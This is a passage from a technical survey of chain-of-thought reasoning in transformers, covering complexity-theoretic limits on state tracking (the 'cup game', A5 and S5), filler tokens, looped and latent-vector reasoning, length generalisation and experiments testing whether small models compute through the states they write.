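Removing steps gradually is a common way to reduce the compute used for reasoning, but Amiri and colleagues warn that it is likely to hit architectural limits. Their theorem does not rule out any constant-factor reduction that the layers and heads can support, so the first few cuts may be easy even if the later ones are impossible.

He and colleagues similarly distinguish the parts of a chain that a model can drop from those it can't. If a constant number of passes could reconstruct some part of the chain from the rest, that part adds nothing to what the model can solve. Compression can remove such parts until only the steps that build on earlier steps remain. They also consider a model that writes a truly serial chain on only a fraction λ of A5 lists. Assuming TC0 ≠ NC1, its accuracy on long lists is at most about 1/60 + λ, which is about 32%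 when λ is 30%.

*Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) used reinforcement learning with a penalty on the length of the whole chain to shorten the reasoning of a model with 1.5 billion parameters by more than 56% on average. No theorem rules out a reduction of this size, which is a little over a factor of two. The form of the penalty also matters, since a fixed penalty for every step made the model much worse at AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, probably because it discouraged long reasoning even on problems that required it.

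These tests use mathematics problems, where nobody knows how many steps are necessary. The model may have cut repetition and checking, or it may have done several steps in one pass. With a finite automaton, researchers know exactly how many updates the answer depends on. In *Critical Thinking*, Lee, Rush and Vafa (2025) gave such tasks to language models of different sizes and kinds of training. For each task, accuracy peaked at a certain number of reasoning tokens. That number was larger for automata that ran for more steps, but it did not depend on how many states the automaton had.

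This is expected if models write out about one update at a time. If a model instead combined updates through large tables, automata with many states would be harder to compress, and the best chain length would probably depend on the number of states. Lee and colleagues also used their finding to predict the best length for a new problem. Discarding answers whose reasoning was far from that length consistently improved accuracy. For these tasks, cutting the reasoning below a certain length made it less accurate, and that length grew with the number of updates.

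*Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) also measures state tracking, on parity and on variables that change through a sequence of assignments. Its fine-tuning moves the intermediate results from the text into the model's hidden states, so the model writes less but still computes one result from another.

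## Can blank tokens, hidden vectors or repeated layers replace written steps?

Writing a state down takes a forward pass and adds a token to the text. Researchers have tried other ways to give a transformer more computation before it answers: adding blank tokens, running the same layers several times, and passing a hidden vector to the next pass in place of a written token. Extra computation can add width (more operations side by side) or depth (more operations one after another). Following cups through a list of swaps takes depth, so each method helps here only if it adds depth as the list grows.

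### Blank tokens

A filler token has fixed content, such as a dot, so it records no result. But every layer still computes a vector at its position, which later positions can use. Some researchers train a special "pause token" for this purpose.

Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, found two tasks that small transformers solve with filler tokens but fail without them. In one of them, 3SUM, the model reads a list of digit strings and decides whether any three add up to zero modulo 10 in every digit. For A = 01, B = 10, C = 73 and D = 27, the answer is yes, because the digits of B, C and D add up to 10 in both places.

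A written chain for this task can list the sums of all pairs: 11, 74, 28, 83, 37, 90. No sum depends on another, so six filler positions can compute them in a single layer. In the next layer, each position checks for a third item that completes its pair. For example, D completes the pair B and C, whose sum is 83. The answer position then checks whether any filler position found a match. Twelve items have 66 pairs, so they need 66 filler positions but no more layers.

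Pfau and colleagues used a four-layer Llama-style model. It reached 100% accuracy on 3SUM with filler tokens, and models without filler did worse even after five times as many training steps. The gap widened as the lists grew to twelve items.

Their other task, 2SUM-Transform, helps explain why repeating a question can be useful. The model has to count the pairs that add up to zero, but a random set of shifts has scrambled the digits. Only the last input token identifies the set, so the model cannot unscramble the items as it reads them. The filler repeats the items after that token, which lets the model unscramble the copies. Accuracy was 94%.

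The models learned to use filler only when some of their training examples contained chains whose tokens could all be computed in parallel, like the list of pair sums. Chains in which later tokens depended on earlier results did not teach them to use it. The running products of the cup game are a chain of this kind.

Filler cannot remove that dependence, because it adds no layers. Even if n input tokens come with n² or n³ dots, the text is only polynomially long, so a circuit of polynomial size and constant depth can still imitate one forward pass. So if TC0 ≠ NC1, no polynomial number of filler tokens is enough for a transformer with a fixed number of layers to solve the cup game at every length. He and colleagues' lemma also applies, because the model still processes the input and filler in a single pass, so its accuracy on long random lists of elements from A5 stays close to 1 in 60.

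In 2023 tests, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better with filler than when they answered directly, but those models are several generations old, and Pfau and colleagues warned against extrapolating from them. If a newer model does better on mathematics problems when dots or a second copy of the question follow the prompt, that would not contradict the limit. Many such problems have parts that a model can work out in parallel, and extra positions give it room to do so. The limit concerns how serial work grows with the input, and a problem with a dozen dependent steps may fit within the model's existing layers.

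### What enough blank tokens can compute

Blank tokens add power within TC0. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) proved in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* that transformers with a fixed number of layers and polynomially many blank tokens solve exactly the problems in TC0. Earlier work had shown that they can't solve any problem outside TC0, but whether they could solve every problem inside it was still open. The proof uses the same idealised attention and layer normalisation as the one-step-per-symbol construction.

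The proof uses the fact that logical formulas about positions in the input can express every TC0 problem. Such a formula may contain "there is a position i such that" and "for most pairs of positions i and j". If it has k variables and the input has length n, nᵏ blank tokens are enough to have one for each way of assigning positions to the variables. For 3SUM with ten items, 1,000 tokens cover every choice of i, j and k. Each token checks its own choice, and the next layer combines the results by attending over the tokens. Each level of nesting in the formula takes one layer, so the number of layers depends on the formula and not on n.

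*Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) finds that this result hardly depends on the type of attention or the size of the vectors, as long as each position has enough memory to store its own index. But with constant precision, meaning a constant number of bits per number, padded transformers reach only AC0.

Padding could also shorten a written chain. Multiplying blocks of (log n)² elements per step required a network that widens with n, because the lookup tables grow. Computing a block's product is a TC0 problem, so a transformer of fixed size should be able to compute the block products at blank positions and then write about n/(log n)² steps. This is an inference from the padding theorem, not a published result. The saving is again too small to matter at realistic lengths.

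### Blank tokens on parity and A5

Amiri and colleagues proved that a hard-attention transformer whose chain of thought contains only filler tokens needs a superpolynomial number of them to compute parity (whether the input has an odd number of 1s). For an input of length n, n ordinary written steps are enough.

The proof uses average sensitivity, which also helps explain why parity is hard to learn. The average sensitivity of parity on n bits is n, but hard-attention transformers compute only functions in AC0, whose average sensitivity is at most a fixed power of log m for a text of m tokens. So m must grow faster than any polynomial in n. The bound doesn't depend on any conjecture. It also covers A5 and S5, because parity is a special case of their word problems, with each 1 standing for a permutation that swaps two pairs of objects and each 0 for the identity.

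Amiri and colleagues also give a construction that uses 2ⁿ + 2 tokens, two layers and one attention head. Each of the first 2ⁿ filler positions has a different n-bit string built into its position vector. In the first layer, each of these positions attends to an input bit that differs from its string, if there is one. Only the position whose string matches the input has no such bit. In the second layer, a later position attends to the matching position and reads off the parity stored there, so the filler works as a lookup table. Ten bits take 1,026 tokens, and twenty bits take about a million.

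Softmax attention can average, so in principle it needs no filler to compute parity. In practice, filler did not help much. When Amiri and colleagues trained softmax transformers on parity with dots in place of the running parities, the models failed on longer lists, even with far more dots than input bits.

He et al. trained models on A5, S5, Z60 and A4 × Z5 with filler in place of the written steps. On all four groups and at every length, mean accuracy stayed within 0.0012 of the guessing rate. But these models were trained only on the final answer, and they failed even to add eight numbers modulo 60, as did models trained the same way without a chain. He et al. conclude that the models learned nothing, so the results neither support nor test the theorems.

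### Running the same layers again

A looped transformer applies one block of layers repeatedly, feeding the output vectors at all positions back in as the next input. This adds depth without adding weights, so a three-layer block that runs ten times is thirty layers deep. The model can also run the block more times on longer inputs, while an ordinary stack of layers has a fixed depth.

*Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues, 2024) shows that looped transformers can compose n group elements in about log₂n repetitions. The method is an associative scan, in which each layer doubles the number of consecutive elements whose product a position holds. In an ordinary transformer, each layer can have its own fixed distance to look back, such as one position, then two, then four. A looped block reuses the same weights, so the distance has to be part of the data it processes.

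Pointers are one way to do this. Each position stores a product and a pointer to the position just before the stretch that the product covers. In each repetition:

1. An attention head fetches the product and the pointer stored at the position that the current pointer names.
2. The feedforward network puts the fetched product in front of its own, using the table of pairs.
3. The fetched pointer replaces the old one.

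A marker at position 0 holds the identity and points to itself, so positions that have finished no longer change. For the cup game played twice, which gives eight swaps, position 8 goes through these values:

| Repetitions | Pointer | Swaps covered | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 8 | 42315 |
| 1 | 6 | 7–8 | 43215 |
| 2 | 4 | 5–8 | 53412 |
| 3 | 0 | 1–8 | 24153 |

The pointer moves twice as far each time because the position it names has already moved its own pointer by the same distance.

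The scan takes fewer rounds than a written chain but more multiplications. For 1,024 elements, it does 9,217 multiplications in ten rounds, while the chain does 1,023 one after another. Xu and Sato (2026) argue in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* that one repetition takes about as long as generating one token on modern hardware. A chain reuses stored results from earlier passes, so each token needs little arithmetic, but the time goes into reading memory. A loop recomputes every position, which keeps the processor busy.

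Saunshi and colleagues prove that a looped model can also simulate T steps of a written chain with T repetitions, so it never needs more rounds than a model that writes. Merrill and Sabharwal combine loops with blank tokens. They show that with polynomial padding and about (log n)ᵈ repetitions, a transformer solves exactly the problems in TCᵈ, the class for threshold circuits of depth proportional to (log n)ᵈ. Padding provides the circuit's width, while looping provides its depth. TC¹ contains NC¹, so logarithmically many repetitions are enough for every finite automaton.

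Models trained to repeat layers work well on some small tasks. Saunshi and colleagues trained models to add up to 32 three-digit numbers with no written steps. On 32 numbers, a single layer scored 0.0%, one layer looped twelve times scored 99.6%, and twelve separate layers scored 100%. However, addition is commutative and needs little depth in principle.

Their p-hop task is closer to state tracking. The model starts from the last letter of a 256-letter sequence, jumps back to the letter that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one, and repeats this p times. One layer looped six times reached 99.5% accuracy with 32 hops, where guessing gives 25%. Six passes are too few to make 32 hops one at a time, so the model probably combines hops in something like pointer doubling, which would cover exactly 32 in five rounds.

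### Hidden vectors in place of tokens

Coconut ("chain of continuous thought"), a method by Shibo Hao and colleagues, uses the last vector of each pass as the next input instead of writing a token. Researchers call this a latent step. In the cup game, the first pass could produce a vector that represents the row 32145, the second could turn it into one for 52143, and so on for four passes.

One latent step can carry far more information than one token. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most log₂100,000, or about 16.6 bits. The small models that He and colleagues trained use vectors of 512 numbers, which hold 8,192 bits if each number has 16. The table shows the smallest number of tokens or vectors that could hold one state, assuming a perfect encoding:

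| State | Bits | Tokens | Vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light switch | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Order of 5 cups | 6.9 | 1 | 1 |
| Order of 52 cards | 225.6 | 14 | 1 |
| Order of 1,000 objects | 8,529 | 514 | 2 |

For a pack of cards, one vector could replace the 52 tokens a model needs to name the cards one by one. For the five cups, a vector saves no tokens, because one token is already enough. In both cases, a model that applies one update per step still needs a thousand latent steps for a thousand swaps.

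To reduce the number of rounds, the model has to use the spare room for several results at once. Xu and Sato describe a computation as a graph in which each node is one operation and the edges show which results it uses. They prove that a written chain can evaluate the graph in a number of steps proportional to its number of nodes. Latent steps and loops can do so in a number of iterations proportional to its depth, the length of its longest path. Multiplying 1,024 elements in pairs gives a graph with 1,023 operations and a depth of 10.

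Latent vectors used this way require a much larger network. After the first round, a latent vector has to hold 512 products. If the feedforward network computes them all at once, it needs 512 copies of the 14,400-entry S5 multiplication table, or about 7.4 million entries. Longer lists need proportionally more entries, and Xu and Sato allow a different model for each input length. A looped transformer avoids this growth because every input position has its own vector, which can hold one of the products.

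The methods compare as follows for 1,024 elements of S5, if the written and latent chains apply one update at a time except where the table notes otherwise:

| Method | What one round passes to the next | Serial rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Written chain | one token | 1,024 |
| Latent chain | one vector | 1,024 |
| Latent chain, multiplying in pairs | one vector with room for 512 products | 10 |
| Looped block | one vector at every position | 10 |
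| Filler tokens | nothing, since there is only one pass | no more than the model's layers |

He and colleagues point out that their constant-pass lemma still applies when each pass outputs a vector, even one whose size is polynomial in n. A fixed number of latent steps is therefore no better than a fixed number of tokens, and if TC0 ≠ NC1, the number of steps has to grow with n for A5 and S5. A vector's larger capacity can change how fast that number has to grow, depending on how the vector's size grows with n.

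Xu and Sato prove that, with vectors of polynomial size and log precision, (log n)ᵏ latent steps or loops solve exactly the problems in TCᵏ, while a written chain of the same length stays within TCᵏ⁻¹. A polynomial-size circuit can try every possible value of log n written tokens in parallel, so each group of log n tokens adds only a constant amount of depth. The circuit can't do the same for log n of these vectors, because they have too many possible values.

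The counting argument also applies if each vector has a fixed number of bits. A chain of log₂n vectors with 8,192 bits each has n to the power 8,192 possible values, which is still polynomial in n. So if TC0 ≠ NC1, a latent chain of fixed-size vectors must also be longer than any constant multiple of log n for S5. This bound isn't useful for real models, because one 8,192-bit vector can already hold about 1,186 elements of S5.

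The same reasoning applies to other ways of avoiding written steps. A model that learns to answer in one pass by imitating another model's chains is still limited to what one pass can compute. Diffusion language models fill in a whole text over a series of rounds, and He and colleagues note that a fixed number of rounds has the same limit. If the number of rounds grows with the input, the successive drafts can replace the chain.

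Written chains have one advantage in Xu and Sato's comparison. Their random sampling lets a model estimate how many solutions a problem has in cases where a deterministic latent model cannot. Tracking a finite automaton needs no randomness, so this advantage does not help with the cup game.

### A comparison on three groups

Zhang and colleagues trained several of these designs on the word problems of Z60, A4 × Z5 and A5, with the same number of layers and the same vector size for each. They tested a plain transformer, one with pause tokens, a looped one, a recurrent one and one with a written chain. They also tested older recurrent networks such as the LSTM, which reads one symbol at a time and passes a hidden vector from each symbol to the next. They counted an output as correct only if every state in it was right.

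The pause, looped and recurrent transformers handled longer lists than the plain transformer, but all three failed on long enough lists. The transformer with a written chain stayed almost perfect on all three groups, even on lists with a hundred times as many elements as the model had layers. LSTMs also solved all three tasks. An LSTM effectively takes one latent step per symbol, so this shows that hidden vectors can replace written steps one for one, at least in a network that must process its input serially.

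Some of the transformers' failures have causes other than a lack of depth. A4 × Z5 has a constant-depth solution, but the constant-depth models did not learn it at every length. The looped models would need only a modest number of repetitions to handle every list in the experiment if they learned the scan.

The models in this comparison also differed in more than how they got extra computation. The written-chain and pause models were decoders, which generate text from left to right, while the plain, looped and recurrent transformers were encoders that labelled every input position with its running product. Zhang and colleagues chose this setup so that all the models would train on the same labels. As a result, the looped model never received the previous state as an input, while the chain model did at every step.

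This also helped the chain model handle lists unlike those it was trained on. Zhang and colleagues divided the elements of each group into subsets, such as the three-cycles and five-cycles of A5, and trained on lists that each drew from a single subset. On test lists that mixed the subsets, the chain model remained perfect and the LSTM did not. The running products in the A5 training lists still took all 60 values, so the chain model saw every pair of a state and an element. A model that looks up one pair at a time needs only those pairs to handle a mixed list.

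A looped model that learns the scan is harder to train than a model that writes out a chain, because it has to compute products that never appear among its labels. For example, it needs the product of elements 5 to 8, but every label is a product that starts from the first element. In a written chain, each intermediate result the model needs is also a training target.

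## Does the step-by-step method carry over to longer inputs than those in training?

A model that writes one state per symbol applies the same kind of update at every step, so a list of 30 symbols should be longer than a list of 20 but no harder. Zhang and colleagues tested this. They trained a transformer to write chains for lists of up to 20 group elements, then gave it longer lists. For comparison, they did the same with an LSTM. The table shows their accuracy:

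| List length | 20 | 21 | 22 | 23 | 24 | 25 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer with a chain | 0.99 | 0.983 | 0.868 | 0.527 | 0.24 | 0.088 | 0 |
| LSTM | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Ordinary accumulation of errors can't explain this collapse. A model that completes 99% of its 20-step chains correctly makes a mistake about once in 2,000 steps. At that rate, it would still complete almost 99% of its 24-step chains correctly.

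The transformer probably fails on longer inputs because it can't reliably find the next symbol. The table of updates is the same at every length, but on the 21st pass the model has to find a 21st symbol, which it never did in training. The LSTM doesn't have this problem because it receives its symbols one by one. Zhang and colleagues had also removed the position vectors from their transformer. Removing them usually helps with longer inputs, but it meant the model had to find its place in some other way, such as counting.

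A model trained on short lists need not learn a search that works at every length. If the training lists have at most 20 symbols, a rule that finds the i-th symbol for every i and a rule that finds it only up to i = 20 fit the data equally well. The existence proof for chains with one step per symbol shows only that a transformer can implement the first rule.

The way a transformer encodes positions affects how well it handles inputs longer than those in training. In *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models*, transformers without position encodings got worse as soon as inputs exceeded the training length. Transformers with rotary encodings, which represent the distance between two tokens by rotating their vectors, continued to perform well on inputs up to roughly ten times that length. These results apply to the easier kinds of update, such as overwriting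 a variable. On the hardest kind, the transformers did not fully learn the task even at the training lengths.

Long chains can also fail in larger, pretrained models. Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026), in *Boule or Baguette?*, fine-tuned language models to judge whether statements in propositional logic are true. Some models wrote a proof before answering, and others answered directly. The test statements needed longer proofs than those in training. On the statements with the longest proofs, the models that answered directly scored up to 50 percentage points higher. The models that wrote proofs made fewer ordinary mistakes but often failed to finish. A true-or-false answer can be right by luck or through a shortcut, so the higher scores don't show that the direct models could do the reasoning.

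### What an idealised learner can extend

*Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, by Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues, studies which chains can carry over to every length. It replaces ordinary training with an idealised learner that is given every correct chain up to some length n and picks the simplest transformer that fits them all. The learner may choose only transformers in which the direct effect of one position on another depends on the distance between them and is zero beyond a fixed distance.

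C-RASP is a small programming language whose programs count the earlier positions that meet a condition, then add, subtract and compare those counts. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) proves that the idealised learner generalises to longer inputs on any task that a C-RASP program can solve.

Without a chain of thought, C-RASP programs can do little state tracking. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (Yang, Veseli and colleagues, 2026) identifies exactly which finite automata these programs can simulate. They cannot simulate any group with more than one element, which rules out even the light switch. They also cannot simulate the memory unit that recalls the most recent overwrite.

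A chain of thought helps, but Kraus and colleagues prove that it can solve only problems in TC0, however long it is, if the vocabulary is fixed and a C-RASP program generates the chain. If TC0 ≠ NC1, such a chain cannot solve the S5 word problem. The result covers models with no position encodings or with a separate vector for each position. They expect the same limit for rotary encodings.

The argument follows what the chain can learn about the input:

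1. When the model writes a chain token, each count it uses is the sum of a count over the input and a count over the chain so far.
2. The count over the input is a single number between 0 and n, and it stays the same for the rest of the chain.
3. A program has a fixed number of counts, say ten. Apart from the last few input symbols, which a program can look at directly, ten numbers are all that the chain ever learns about the input.
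4. A constant-depth circuit can compute these numbers. There are at most (n + 1)¹⁰ combinations of them, a polynomial number, so the circuit can store the final answer for each one in a table.

For 1,000 swaps, the ten numbers contain about 100 bits, more than enough to hold the final row of the cup game, which needs only seven. The obstacle is that a constant-depth computation has to produce the numbers, so if they determined the right row at every length, a TC0 circuit could find it too.

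This limit doesn't apply to the one-step-per-symbol construction because it compares a count at the end of the chain with a count at a distant input position. C-RASP and the idealised learner both exclude such comparisons.

The theorem implies that for infinitely many training lengths, the learner fails at some longer length. That length could be far beyond the training data, so a model that handles lists twice as long as those it was trained on would not contradict the theorem. The theorem also works in only one direction, so a problem in TC0 may still have no chain of thought that extends to longer inputs.

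### A parity chain that only counts

Parity is in TC0, and Kraus and colleagues found a chain of thought for it that carries over to inputs longer than those in training. In the usual chain, the model writes the parity after every bit, so 1101 gives odd, even, even, odd. To write the fourth step, the model has to find the fourth bit.

Their chain never looks for a particular bit. It starts with E for even and alternates between E and O until it contains one more letter than the input has 1s. The input 1101 has three 1s, so the chain develops like this:

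| Chain so far | Letters written | Next token |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 0 | E |
| E | 1 | O |
| E O | 2 | E |
| E O E | 3 | O |
| E O E O | 4 | end marker |

After the end marker, the model copies the last letter, O, so the answer is odd. Each decision needs only the number of 1s in the input, the number of letters written and the previous token. The chain is also shorter on average, since it skips the 0s.

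The method works only because the order of the bits doesn't matter, unlike the order of the swaps in the cup game.

### Signposts and recorded changes

Kraus and colleagues identify two operations that tend to fail on longer inputs. The first is copying a string with repetitions. Suppose a model has just copied "swap 1 and 3" and must next copy the instruction that follows it. In a long list the same swap occurs many times, so a search for it matches every occurrence.

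One remedy is to attach a distinct token, called a signpost, to each input symbol. In a list of swaps, for example, the third swap carries signpost 3, so the model next looks for signpost 4. The vocabulary then has to grow with the list, which breaks the theorem's assumption of a fixed vocabulary. Because the model can look up each position separately, a fixed set of counts no longer contains everything it can learn about the input.

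The second operation is finding the latest value of something that has changed several times. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) shows that C-RASP can't express a version of this task. Counting how often each value was written doesn't determine which was written last.

The remedy is to record each change as a pair, with the old value and the new one. In the four-swap cup game, position 3 holds C at first, and its contents then change from C to A, from A to E, and from E to B. The model can find the current cup by counting:

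| Cup | There at the start | Moved in | Moved out | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| E | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Only the cup at position 3 has a balance of 1. This stays true however often the contents change, because each value that leaves subtracts 1 and each value that arrives adds 1.

With both remedies, Kraus and colleagues prove that the idealised learner can simulate any Turing machine on inputs longer than those in training. Each machine step takes four tokens: the machine's state, the signpost of the current cell, a separator, and a token for the change, if any. A finite automaton is a Turing machine that reads its input left to right and never writes, so simulating it this way takes about four tokens per symbol. It doesn't need recorded changes, since its whole state is a single token a fixed distance back.

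A real model can have only finitely many signposts, but Kraus and colleagues point out that a context window of N tokens needs only N/2. During training, they start the numbering at a random point so that even short examples use the high numbers.

In *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete*, Jiang, Hahn and colleagues (2025) get past the limit by changing the position encodings instead. They show that C-RASP chains with relative position encodings can carry out any computation. Without these encodings, the chains can do so for inputs that repeat a single symbol, which makes sense because the length alone describes such an input. Kraus and colleagues object that nobody has yet trained language models with the required encodings, and that the chains may be much longer than a Turing machine's running time.

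### What the formats cost and how far they reach

Kraus and colleagues trained six-layer GPT-2 models with 25 million parameters on chains for up to 30 updates and tested them on up to 60. Their S5 task is the cup game with five labelled boxes in place of the positions. The tokeniser splits the text at spaces, which makes it easy to count the tokens in the example chains:

| Chain format | Tokens per swap | Fixed cost at the end | Total for 30 swaps | Total for 60 swaps |
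|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap, then the contents of all five boxes | 14 | none | 420 | 840 |
| The same with signposts | 20 | none | 600 | 1,200 |
| Signposts, then only the two changes | 13 | about 125 | about 515 | about 905 |

Signposts, which number each instruction and label both boxes, add six tokens per swap. Recording only the changes saves seven tokens per swap but requires a closing section that works out the balance of every object in every box. Combining the two is shorter than the plain format only after 125 swaps. The length of all three formats grows linearly with the number of swaps, so the remedies change only the constants.

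The plain format worked poorly on inputs longer than those in training. With signposts, the models handled lists up to 1.7 times the training length, or about 51 swaps, and recording changes improved the results further. On parity, the counting chain still worked at twice the training length, while the usual chain failed.

To see which errors each remedy removes, Kraus and colleagues used a variant with only two kinds of object, so that the same object appears in several boxes. With signposts, the model copied far fewer instructions wrongly. On longer lists, the first error was then usually a wrong update to the state, and such errors stayed rare when the model recorded changes.

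These numbers come from the best three of the 21 combinations of random seed and settings that Kraus and colleagues tried for each format. They chose the three using validation data that included lists longer than those in training. They also had to give the signposts seven times the usual weight in the training loss. When they trained on lists of up to 50 swaps, only one run with both remedies worked on longer lists, and they suspect that the models needed more training. They attribute this partly to the number of tokens per step.

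The remedies also helped pretrained models without extra training. When Kraus and colleagues prompted three open models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, to number their steps in the S5 task, accuracy generally improved, especially on longer lists.

Another way to avoid searching for the next instruction is to copy the remaining instructions into every step, so that the next one is always close by. *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) tested chains of this kind on sequences of string operations such as reversing and substituting. Models did worse when the steps left out the remaining operations and the full input. For state tracking, these chains get long quickly. Thirty swaps would require copying 435 instructions, and sixty would require 1,770. Models also tend to fail at copying lists with repetitions when the inputs are longer.

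### A proof that training finds the method

Huang and colleagues study training and get a more positive result. They prove that a one-layer transformer trained by gradient descent learns to write out the states one by one and can then handle longer lists than those it was trained on.

In their task, every state has its own name. To follow cup A through the four swaps, the input would be

b = swap₁(a), c = swap₂(b), d = swap₃(c), e = swap₄(d),

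and the chain would be a = 1, b = 3, c = 5, d = 5, e = 5. After writing c = 5, the model looks for the instruction that has c on its right-hand side, which is d = swap₃(c). The names work like signposts. When Huang and colleagues shuffled the instructions, their trained models still found the right one by its name.

In the first stage of training, the model solves problems with one update while its attention stays uniform, and the feedforward network learns the table of updates. In the second stage, the table stays fixed while the attention learns, from problems with two updates, to find the right instruction and the current state.

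The table works the same way at any length, so only the attention can fail on longer lists. Some of its weight always falls on the wrong entries, and this stray weight grows with the number of entries. If it is 0.1% on a short list, it will be roughly 9% on a list a hundred times as long. The smaller the stray weight is at the end of training, the longer the lists the method can handle.

Huang and colleagues distinguish two cases:

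- **Exactly one update leads from any state to any other.** Addition modulo 6 is an example. After training on one and two updates, the model handles lists of up to about dᶜ updates, where d is the size of the vocabulary and c is a constant between 0 and 1.
- **Many updates lead from one state to another.** This is the case when the model follows a single cup, because 24 of the 120 rearrangements move it from position 1 to position 3. Here a model trained on lists of some length can handle lists twice as long.

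Their explanation is that in the second case, the model can attend to the wrong instruction and still get the right answer, so training doesn't force its attention to become precise. This can't be the whole reason, because wrong instructions give the right answer almost as often in one task as in the other. A random rearrangement of five cups moves cup A to the right place one time in five, and a random number modulo 6 gives the right sum one time in six. Their proof points to another difference, which is that when a model follows one cup, the table it learns depends unevenly on the state and the update. This makes it harder to balance attention between the two.

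In the second case, the model can learn to solve longer problems by repeatedly solving problems twice as long as those it trained on and then training on its own answers. Huang and colleagues prove that this eventually covers every length for which there are enough names.

Their experiments are consistent with this. They trained one-layer models on lists of five updates and counted an output as correct only if every state was right. For addition modulo 6, the models were almost perfect on lists of up to 160. For S5, accuracy fell at much shorter lengths, but after three rounds of training on its own answers, for lists of 10, 20 and then 40, the S5 model also reached 160.

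### Why the two results do not conflict

The limit proved by Kraus and colleagues and the guarantee proved by Huang and colleagues rest on different assumptions:

| | Limit for C-RASP chains | Chains with signposts | Chains with named states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Kraus and colleagues | Kraus and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
| Vocabulary | fixed | grows with the list | grows with the list |
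| Finding the next update | counting, or looking back a fixed distance | matching signposts | matching names |
| Learner | idealised | idealised | gradient descent in stages, on one layer |
| Result | nothing outside TC0 extends to all lengths | anything computable extends | groups extend, by doubling in the harder case |

The main difference is the vocabulary. Huang and colleagues never reuse a name within a list, so a model with 1,000 names can follow at most 999 updates. Kraus and colleagues note this and call the two results complementary. Neither result shows that a transformer with a fixed vocabulary and ordinary position encodings can learn the cup game at every length.

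Huang and colleagues also make the search easier in other ways. Their model reads and writes each five-token clause as a single unit, so it never has to copy an instruction token by token. They fix most of the attention weights at zero, leaving only those that compare names. Their proof therefore covers gradient descent only on a model that already has the right structure for the task. In the harder case, the proof guarantees only the doubling, and the evidence that models fail soon after that comes from the experiments.

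Kraus and colleagues prove what an idealised learner would choose. Their limit doesn't predict the length at which a real model breaks down, and it can't explain a collapse as early as the one in Zhang and colleagues' model, which began within two or three symbols of the training length.

Treating each step as a unit may also explain why the S5 models reached 160 updates after training on 40 in one study, but only about 51 after training on 30 in the other. With signposts, a model must write 20 tokens in the right order for every swap, and a mistake in any important token can spoil the rest of the chain.

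## Do small trained models really compute through the states they write?

A model can write a correct list of running products without using it, for example by computing each product directly from the input. Researchers therefore test separately whether the final answer depends on the chain's contents and whether the model computes each state from the previous written state and the next input symbol, as in the construction with one step per symbol.

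### Erasing the chain

To test whether a trained model's answer depends on its chain, He and colleagues let the model write the chain, replaced it with filler, random tokens or a fixed template, and then asked for the answer.

On A5, the four-layer models scored 1.000 with the chain at every list length from 8 to 128. With any of the three replacements, they scored between 0.0148 and 0.0188, about the same as guessing (0.0167). If TC0 ≠ NC1, models without the chain must fail on long enough lists, because they produce the answer in a single pass over the input and some irrelevant text.

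Reinforcement learning rewards only the final answer, so it could in principle have taught the models another way to reach it. He and colleagues tested this on lists of 32 elements with the algorithms GRPO, RLOO and PPO. They first trained a model that already solved the task, but every attempt earned the full reward, so training changed nothing. They then started from a model that had trained on chains for only 3,000 steps and still made many mistakes. After 1,500 steps of reinforcement learning, the models scored between 0.709 and 0.804 with the chain and between 0.014 and 0.019 without it.

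On the other tasks, what is left without a chain depends on how the model was trained. The table compares models that learned to write a chain with models that never had one but received the running products as targets:

| Task | Guessing rate | Trained with a chain, chain intact | Trained with a chain, chain erased | Trained without a chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z60 | 1/60 | solved | guessing rate | solved |
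| A4 × Z5 | 1/60 | solved | guessing rate | about 1/4 |
| S5 | 1/120 | solved | guessing rate | about 1/60 |
| A5 | 1/60 | solved | guessing rate | guessing rate |
| Parity | 1/2 | solved | guessing rate | solved in 15 of 18 runs |

The last column shows how much of each answer the models could find by counting. It is for lists of 128 elements, except for parity, where the runs cover several lengths. The chain-trained models found none of it once their chains were erased, even on Z60, where adding up the inputs is enough. They had never needed to learn to count, because the answer was always the last token of the chain. So erasing the chain on Z60 shows what those models had learned, while on A5 it also reflects a limit on what any model can do in one pass.

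Erasing the chain is a weak test of whether a model computes through the states it writes. If the last token of the chain is the answer, the model only has to copy it, and erasing the chain removes that token. A model that wrote 127 random elements and then the correct product would fail in the same way. However, the four-layer models could not have produced that product in one pass, since models of the same size failed on long lists when they had no chain or a shortened one. The earlier tokens must have contributed something, but erasing the whole chain does not show how.

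Milder changes to the chain, such as shuffling its tokens, are harder to interpret. He et al. hand-built two models that write the same chain, the running products followed by many copies of the final one. One model answers with the most frequent token in the chain. The other checks the chain's order and gives a fixed answer if the order is wrong. After He et al. shuffled the tokens, the first model still scored 1.000 and the second scored at most 0.018. A drop in score after shuffling can therefore come entirely from how a model reads its chain.

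### What happens inside one step

Zhang and colleagues used patching to look for the parts of a twelve-layer GPT-2-style model that compute the next state on A5, as Li and colleagues did with models that had no chain of thought. In a run that already contained the correct states up to qᵢ₋₁, they replaced the output of one attention head or feedforward network with its output on a prompt that leads to a different next state, and measured how far the prediction moved towards that state.

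Two groups of components mattered at every step of the chain. The feedforward network in the first layer, at the position of the symbol xᵢ, prepares the symbol for later use. The feedforward networks in the last few layers, at the position of qᵢ₋₁, produce the next state. The last layer alone accounted for 72% of the increase in the correct state's score.

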